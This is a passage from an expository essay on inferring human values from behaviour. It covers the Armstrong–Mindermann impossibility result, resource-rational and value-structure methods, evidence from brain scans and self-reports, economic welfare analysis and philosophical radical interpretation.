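Suppose that a minute to think changes the anchored buyer's average price from $18.75 + s/4 to $22.50 + s/10. Both rules give $25 when s is 25. If further thought keeps weakening the pull towards the digits while the price at s = 25 stays the same, the buyer's price will approach $25 whatever the digits are. On a resource-rational account, this is a reason to treat $25 as the value and the pull as a shortcut.

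The observer separates values from noise and bias by assuming that thinking longer brings people closer to what they want. This assumption is false for someone who talks themselves out of a holiday they would have enjoyed, and the observer would then mistake the rationalisation for what the person values.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that assuming resource rationality may avoid the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found with simplicity. The assumption excludes the reversed pair, since working hard against one's own reward is a poor use of effort, but it allows the greedy pair, in which the person makes no mistakes and hardly needs to plan. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise a similar difficulty with a utility function that gives 1 to the purchases a person made and 0 to all others. They propose treating utility functions that are hard to compute as less plausible, but checking purchases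 against a list is easy. An observer therefore also needs some restriction on what people can want.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models one such limit by trying to infer from people's actions what they fail to pay attention to. The method combines deep reinforcement learning with a cognitive model of attention. Banerjee and colleagues used it to estimate the attentional strategies of artificial drivers in scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of real driving records. The experiment shows that the method works at a realistic scale, but because the drivers were artificial, it does not yet show that the method interprets human drivers correctly.

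Human drivers would be difficult to interpret when inattention and indifference look alike. A driver who passes too close to a cyclist may not have noticed the cyclist or may not have cared. Anyone who infers inattention assumes that the driver would have wanted to keep a safe distance, and so misjudges the driver's values if the driver saw the cyclist and did not care.

### Inferring values from other values

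The methods above treat each reward as a list of numbers to fill in from behaviour. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that this ignores how values depend on one another. Most people have never found a scorpion in their bedroom, so their behaviour has never shown that they would dislike it. Yet de Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would not want one there, because it would threaten other things the cousin presumably values, such as health.

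He represents this structure with a formula. The total value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over all outcomes x that o affects.

Here r(o) is the value of o for its own sake, and Impact(o, x) is the difference o makes to the expected value of x, according to the person's beliefs. Suppose Miriam rates having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes a vaccine lowers her risk from 10 percent to 4 percent. The vaccine raises the expected value from −10 to −4, so being vaccinated is worth 6 to her even if it has no value for its own sake.

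If Miriam gets vaccinated, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might assign a reward to being vaccinated. A machine with that reward would keep arranging vaccinations after the vaccine had stopped working. A machine that had inferred why she wanted the vaccine would look for another way to prevent the flu. It could also work out how she would value things her recorded behaviour doesn't cover, including disasters that have never happened.

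This structure gives an observer some grounds for suspecting a bias. If the anchored buyer really valued a keyboard more when the digits were 80, we might expect the high digits to help with something else the buyer cares about, and they don't. But a liking for olives doesn't serve anything else either, so the formula has to include it as a value for its own sake, r(o), and it can include the pull towards the digits in the same way. An observer who dismissed every value without further support would therefore dismiss tastes as well as the anchor.

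The conclusion about Macron's cousin also depends on assuming that strangers share basic values such as health. Pooling with separate rewards relied on the opposite assumption, that whatever everyone shares is planning. Both assumptions are about people in general, and a single person's behaviour cannot show which is right.

Value-to-value inference also assumes that people value whatever they believe serves their more basic values. Suppose Miriam dreads the flu and trusts the vaccine but refuses the injection. The inference implies that she wants the injection, so a machine using it might book her an appointment. We could explain her refusal by adding a strong dislike of needles to her values, or by saying that she failed to act on her values, and the formula is consistent with either explanation.

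False beliefs raise a different problem. Suppose a smoker gets 5 units of pleasure from smoking, rates serious illness at −100, and believes that smoking adds 1 percentage point to the risk of it. By the formula, smoking is worth 5 − 1 = 4 to the smoker. If it actually adds 20 points, the formula gives 5 − 20 = −15 with accurate beliefs. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should serve what the smoker wants now or what they would want if they knew the risk.

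## Evidence from inside the mind and from people's own judgements of error

Every method so far has inferred values from behaviour by making assumptions about how people plan. An observer might also examine the process that produces the behaviour, or ask people which of their choices were mistakes. The impossibility theorem compares planner-reward pairs only by the policy they produce, so it leaves open whether either kind of evidence could separate them.

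### Two programs that make the same call

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a hand of poker between Alice and Bob. Alice must either call, in which case the better hand takes the money, or fold and give up. She has a full house of kings and tens, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. The 45 cards Alice cannot see make 990 possible pairs, so by counting cards she would put Bob's chance of having the winning pair at 1 in 990. But Bob has been playing very confidently, which suggests that he has an excellent hand.

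Suppose Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls. She may want money and expect to win, or she may want to seduce Bob and expect to flatter him by losing. In this hand, the reward functions for these two motives are exact negatives of each other. We could exclude the earlier sign reversals by assuming that people serve their own values better than chance, but that assumption doesn't exclude this one. Calling is sensible on both accounts, because they also give Alice different beliefs about who will win.

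Suppose we can read the program that Alice runs. It might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if that chance is above one half, which would suggest that she wants money. Or it might estimate her chance from Bob's behaviour and call if that chance is below one half, which would suggest that she wants Bob.

| Alice's cards | Bob's manner | Program that wants money | Program that wants Bob |
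|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Confident | Calls | Calls |
| Strong | Hesitant | Calls | Folds |
| Weak | Confident | Folds | Calls |
| Weak | Hesitant | Folds | Folds |

The programs act differently in two of the four cases, so we could also tell them apart by watching more hands. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that we could learn what a human Alice wants by watching her in other situations, such as when she knows Bob's cards. They add that we already make a huge number of normative assumptions when we interpret other people's behaviour. One such assumption is that Alice wants the same thing in every hand.

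Reading the program seems to answer the question from a single hand only because its variables have helpful names. Suppose we replace the names with random strings. The second program then computes a number x, which is low when Bob is confident, and calls if x is below one half. The same code is compatible with opposite goals. If x is Alice's estimate of her chance of winning, she is calling in order to lose. If x is her estimate of the chance that Bob's cards are good, she takes his confidence for bluffing and is calling in order to win.

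We can compare x with what happens over many hands. If Bob is usually confident because he has strong cards, x rises and falls with Alice's real chance of winning. Her beliefs are then accurate if she wants Bob and wrong if she wants money. To conclude that she wants Bob, we have to assume that the variables in a mind usually represent the things they track. Most people would accept this assumption, but it isn't in the code or the record of hands. It would also lead us to misjudge an Alice who wants money and is wrong about bluffing.

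### Black boxes and white boxes

Armstrong distinguishes several levels of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge covers the agent's policy, which is what it does in response to every input. White-box knowledge adds the parts of its algorithm and the connections between them. Structured white-box knowledge also includes labels that identify which parts are beliefs, which are preferences and which select actions.

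A preference for simplicity helps a great deal in choosing between the many algorithms that produce the same policy, but much less in labelling the parts of an algorithm. If we require only that beliefs and preferences both feed into a part that selects actions, we can label one wire "beliefs", another "preferences" and everything else "action selector". This is the indifferent planner again, and it is simpler than the natural labelling because we don't have to specify where one module ends and the next begins.

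A commenter objected that dividing a system into modules often makes it easier to describe. For example, when hockey teams change ends after the first period, we only need to change each team's goal in our description if we have described it separately from the team's way of playing. Armstrong replied that the division that shortens a description most is unlikely to be the one between preferences and everything else. Hockey also favours the objection unusually well, because we see the same players pursue opposite goals.

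There may be no part of a mind to label as its values. The program of Armstrong's two-button agent is fully known, and nothing in it represents a goal. Another commenter suggested that human preferences might be something that onlookers calculate from many features of a brain, without any part of the brain calculating them.

We can exclude the two wires by setting stricter requirements for what counts as a preference. Armstrong suggests, for instance, that observations should change preferences more slowly than they change beliefs. This seems to correctly exclude the effect of two random digits on the buyer who anchors on them, since the digits change the buyer's valuation immediately. But hunger also quickly changes what people want. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) points out that we can describe someone as having a preference for eating that depends on hunger, or as having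 a constant preference for eating when hungry. We could likewise describe the buyer as having a constant preference for owning keyboards when the digits are high, which would meet the requirement because it never changes.

Simplicity also fails to settle the sign, however much we know about the brain, because the routine that reverses both signs stays equally short whatever other evidence, D, we have:

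|K(p, R | D) − K(−p, −R | D)| ≤ c

for some constant c that does not depend on D. A complete brain scan can therefore favour one pair over its reverse only if we assume something about how brain activity relates to values.

### Value signals in the brain

*Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* suggests that brain scans could help show what the variables in a human mind represent. Neuroscientists have found plausible candidates for a value signal. For instance, activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, tends to rise with the amount people will pay for something.

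In 2008, Hilke Plassmann and colleagues scanned 20 people while they tasted wines labelled with prices. Without telling them, the researchers served the same wine as both a $10 bottle and a $90 bottle. People said they enjoyed it more at the higher price, and they also showed more activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex. If this activity measures what people value, the higher price made the wine better for them. We would need some other standard to say that the price had misled them. A scan of the anchored buyer might similarly show a stronger value signal after high digits, and we would still have to decide whether that signal reflected an error.

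The brain also has more than one signal that could count as a reward. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish "wanting" from "liking". Rats that have lost almost all the dopamine in certain regions stop seeking food, but their facial reactions to sugar remain normal. Berridge and Robinson argue that in addiction, people can come to want a drug more without liking it more. A machine that treated the wanting signal as the reward would keep supplying the drug.

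Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, use neuroscience more cautiously. They argue that one brain system learns which cues predict rewards, and that repeated use of an addictive substance makes it malfunction when the person encounters cues linked to the drug. They conclude that we should judge addicts' welfare by choices made away from those cues. Their evidence is more useful because it concerns a forecast, which we can compare with what happens. We still have to assume that a choice based on a bad forecast is a poor guide to what someone wants, but few people would dispute that.

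### What people say about their mistakes

A commenter on Kokotajlo's reply to Armstrong and Mindermann argued that they had proved the wrong theorem, because an explanation should fit everything we observe, including people saying things like "if I was more rational, I would be exercising right now". The commenter thought such statements give information about the planner and the reward separately, and so rule out the degenerate pairs. Physicists have no equivalent evidence about which features of the universe are laws and which are initial conditions.

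Suppose someone eats breakfast and then watches television. They say that eating breakfast was better than skipping it, but that exercising would have been better than watching television. The table shows whether each statement is true under each explanation.

| Explanation | "Breakfast was better than no breakfast" | "Exercise would have been better than television" |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | True | True |
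| Indifferent | False | False |
| Greedy | True | False |
| Negated greedy | False | True |
| Negated intended | False | False |

Only the intended pair makes both statements true. If we assume that people are usually right about their successes and mistakes, we can exclude the other four, including the pair with reversed signs. Reports of mistakes alone would not exclude the negated greedy pair, which treats everything the person does as a mistake.

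Armstrong replied that a statement is also an action, and we have to decide whether to believe it. A complete policy already includes everything the person would say, and all five pairs predict both statements. In the greedy pair, the person says that exercise would have been better because saying so is rewarded. A real person might similarly say it to appear disciplined. Armstrong compares such statements to a dishonest politician's speech, and argues that the problem remains even if the evidence includes everything that everyone has written.

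We also have to know what the person's words mean, because the reversed pair makes both statements true if "better" means "worse" in their language. So the commenter's argument assumes that we understand the words and that the person is honest and has self-knowledge. Both assumptions are reasonable, and with them testimony does exclude the degenerate pairs, as the commenter says.

It is harder to agree on how far to trust people's self-knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and between people. One example comes from the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. Expected utility theory does not allow both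 preferences. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people in 1974 which choices were rational, their answers differed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. The order of the questions can also affect how people judge their own values.

The anchored buyer would probably agree that random digits should not affect the price of a keyboard. That would rule out a preference for high digits, but the buyer might not be able to say whether the keyboard is worth $25, $31.13 or $18.75. Their answer might depend on the last number they heard.

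Sammy Martin, who commented on Armstrong's 2020 post, proposes comparing what people do with what they approve of. Both depend on the same values, so where they differ, at least one must be biased. Suppose the buyer bids $38.75 after hearing the digits 80, but later approves of paying only $28. If the keyboard is worth $28 to the buyer, the bid was $10.75 too high. If it is worth $38.75, the later judgement is $10.75 too low. At any other value, both are wrong. We need a further assumption to tell which of these is the case. Martin accepts that some labelled examples of bias would still be necessary, though perhaps fewer than without the comparison.

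### Armstrong's research agenda

In version 0.9 of his research agenda, Armstrong proposed a way to use such judgements. In the podcast *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the Future of Life Institute describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning. The machine does most of the inference, but people have to build in the correct assumptions.

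The basic unit is a *partial preference*, a comparison that someone makes in their own mental model of the world between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich or poor. Armstrong acknowledges that defining preferences this way is a normative assumption. The definition avoids the impossibility result because it refers to what happens inside a person's head as well as their behaviour.

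People have only a few of these comparisons in mind at any moment. To find others, the machine would predict how the person would answer short hypothetical questions. The questions have to be short because a long series of them could create the preferences that the machine is meant to discover. The machine would then give each preference a weight, extend it to new situations and combine the preferences into one utility function.

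Judgements of error enter mainly as *meta-preferences*, or preferences about what to prefer. Someone who wishes to be free of bias has some idea of what a bias is, and the machine can use that idea to give less weight to the preferences they would consider biased. In a simplified version of the buyer's case, we could give a weight of 3/4 to paying $25 and a weight of 1/4 to paying the dollar amount that matches the digits. If the digits are 80, the weighted average is $38.75. If the machine cuts the second weight by nine tenths because the buyer dislikes arbitrary influences, the average falls to $26.77. For a buyer who didn't mind being influenced by the digits, it would stay at $38.75.

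In the agenda, Armstrong also takes a position on how to treat false beliefs, a question de Font-Reaulx left open in the case of the misinformed smoker. Suppose someone wants to date a particular person because they expect it to make them happy and respected. If they are wrong, the machine should give weight to happiness and respect, and steer them away from the relationship. Armstrong would correct factual errors like this one but not cruelty or selfishness, so a selfish person's utility function would remain selfish.

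This requires many more assumptions than a simplicity prior does. Someone has to decide which mental comparisons count, which questions are too leading, and how to resolve conflicts between preferences. Armstrong hopes these decisions will not matter much as long as the result avoids disasters. A commenter pointed out that once we choose a procedure, there are no "actual preferences" left to check its answer against. Armstrong also expects many people to object when a machine tells them what they really want, however good the procedure is.

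Nobody knows how many judgements a machine would need to start with. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong describes an optimistic scenario in which a few labelled examples, such as a case of anchoring marked as a bias, are enough. The machine could learn roughly what a preference is from these, then learn the rest from psychology papers and novels. In the pessimistic scenario, values and biases are too entangled for this to work. For example, moral ideas of purity seem to reuse the emotion of disgust, and anchoring resembles a taste more than it resembles hindsight bias. The machine would make serious errors whenever it moved beyond its examples.

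Language models have since made the optimistic scenario more plausible for familiar cases. They can usually recognise anchoring in a description of someone's choice, and Horter and colleagues use one to detect biased comparisons. This doesn't conflict with the impossibility result, because the models learned from text in which people had already called such choices mistakes. It also doesn't show that they would judge unfamiliar cases the way we want.

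### The same problem in economics

Economists have traditionally inferred what is good for people from what they choose. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) show in *Choices, situations, and happiness* that this cannot work without further assumptions, even if people are perfectly rational and we can observe unlimited choices. They imagine someone who always chooses cake over an early and painful death, but who would be happiest if death were the only option. Letting this person choose between having both options and having only death would not reveal the preference. The person wants to have no way of avoiding death, but the offer itself provides one, so they would still choose to have both options.

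Common sense excludes this preference, but other cases are more realistic. Someone who always gives money when asked may enjoy giving, or may give out of guilt and wish that nobody had asked. A machine that arranged such requests would need to distinguish these motives. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) tested this kind of problem in a laboratory experiment on redistributing money and found that inferring welfare from choices gave wrong answers, even when people could choose which options to have. Reports of happiness and satisfaction did not fully capture welfare either.

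The result resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's, but Kőszegi and Rabin fix the planner as perfectly rational, and the ambiguity comes from letting people care about the options they did not take. Economists usually remove this ambiguity by assuming that people care only about what they get.

Choices can reveal mistakes as well as preferences, under a suitable assumption. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin describe a woman who bets on coin tosses. After three heads, she chooses a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails over one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. With a fair coin, the first bet pays $102.50 on average and the second $105. If she cares only about the average payout, she must think that tails has a chance of more than about 54 percent. She makes the opposite choice after three tails, and takes the better-paying bets when she has seen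 no tosses. This suggests the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one result makes the other more likely.

Now suppose that after three heads, she would rather have 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails than 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails. Because she expects tails, this is mainly a choice of 4 oranges over 5 apples, so she probably prefers oranges. The choice would be hard to explain if she reasoned correctly about coins. The inference assumes that money is worth the same to her whichever way the coin lands. Nearly everyone would accept this, but her choices alone can't rule out that she enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads. Kőszegi and Rabin prefer to explain her choices by the gambler's fallacy because it also predicts what she will do in new situations.

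Bernheim and Rangel call option x unambiguously better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available, which avoids inferring what people really want. They call the anchor an *ancillary condition*, a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that a planner should not count as part of the options. To identify such conditions, they ask what would change if someone else made the decision. A red car would still be red, but a number the buyer hears before choosing would no longer play the same role.

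Without random scatter, the anchored buyer values the keyboard at between $18.75 and $43.50, depending on the digits. Buying is therefore unambiguously better at any price below $18.75, and not buying is better at any price above $43.50. At $30, the criterion does not rank the two options. This cautious result assumes only that the digits are not part of what is being bought. But because the criterion requires that the worse option never be chosen, random errors can make a clear ranking ambiguous. With the $5 scatter, a buyer who hears 00 will refuse a $15 keyboard about 23 percent of the time, so even that price becomes ambiguous. Algorithmic statistics could help by first separating the scatter from the rule.

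To get more answers, Bernheim and Rangel propose ignoring choices in which people misunderstood their options. For instance, American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look the wrong way, which doesn't show that they wanted to be hit. Brain scans, tests of knowledge and people's own reports can count as evidence of such misunderstandings. This is a narrower use of testimony than the commenter's, since the person has to say that they overlooked or misread some information. Anchoring may not qualify, because the buyer knows what the keyboard is and what it costs.

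Bernheim and Rangel argue that letting people choose which of their own choices should count would just add another choice that could conflict with the others. Resolving that conflict would require a further choice, and so on without end.

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, by Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden, illustrates its objection to removing errors from choices with a man in a cafeteria. He takes cake when it is displayed at the front, and fruit when the fruit is there. If the display affects how much he feels like eating cake, his choice might still depend on it even if he reasoned perfectly and had unlimited attention, memory and self-control. He has made no error of logic or fact, so removing his errors does not tell us which food he really prefers.

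The objection is less damaging to Bernheim and Rangel, who do not claim that the buyer has a hidden valuation of the keyboard. Sugden would instead judge economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people, whether or not people's preferences are consistent. A machine following this approach would offer the buyer the keyboard at a low price and let them decide. This needs fewer assumptions about what people want, but it gives no guidance when the machine has to decide on someone's behalf.

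### Radical interpretation

Philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked how we could understand a complete stranger, a task Donald Davidson called *radical interpretation*. If a stranger utters a sentence whenever it rains, they may mean that it is raining and believe it, or mean something else and have strange beliefs about the weather. We can't work out either the meaning or the beliefs without knowing the other. Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, was to assume that the stranger is mostly right by our own standards, and then work out what the words mean.

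The same difficulty arises with Alice's unnamed variable x and with the word "better" in someone's account of their mistakes. We interpreted both by assuming that the person was mostly right. Davidson argued that we have to make this assumption, because a creature that seemed to be wrong about almost everything would give us no reason to think it had beliefs at all.

In 1974, David Lewis posed a version of the problem in which we know every physical fact about a man named Karl, including the state of his brain, and have to work out his beliefs, desires and language. Under Lewis's principle of charity, we should ascribe to Karl the beliefs and desires he ought to have, given his life so far. Under his rationalization principle, those beliefs and desires should give Karl good reasons for what he does.

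In 1983, Lewis explained why the second principle is not enough. We can start with the correct account of someone's beliefs and desires, distort the beliefs, and then distort the desires to compensate. The new account will fit their behaviour just as well. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, published 35 years later, is similar but has a planner in place of beliefs.

Part of Lewis's remedy was to favour desires that we can describe in terms of natural properties over contrived desires. For example, we should assume that someone wants a long life, not that they want a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want to live for an even number of weeks. Wanting a keyboard more because one's social security number ends in high digits is also a contrived desire. Favouring natural desires resembles using a simplicity prior with a particular choice of programming language.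 But wanting a short life is as natural as wanting a long one, so we also need a view about what is reasonable to want in order to exclude reversed desires.

These principles are as clearly normative as Armstrong and Mindermann's assumptions, and people agree on some of them more than others. Almost everyone would accept that a stranger probably wants to avoid pain and knows when it is raining. People agree less about what others ought to want from life. If a monk takes a vow of celibacy, an interpreter who shares his faith will think the vow reflects his values, while one who finds celibacy senseless may look for a fear or a false belief to explain it.
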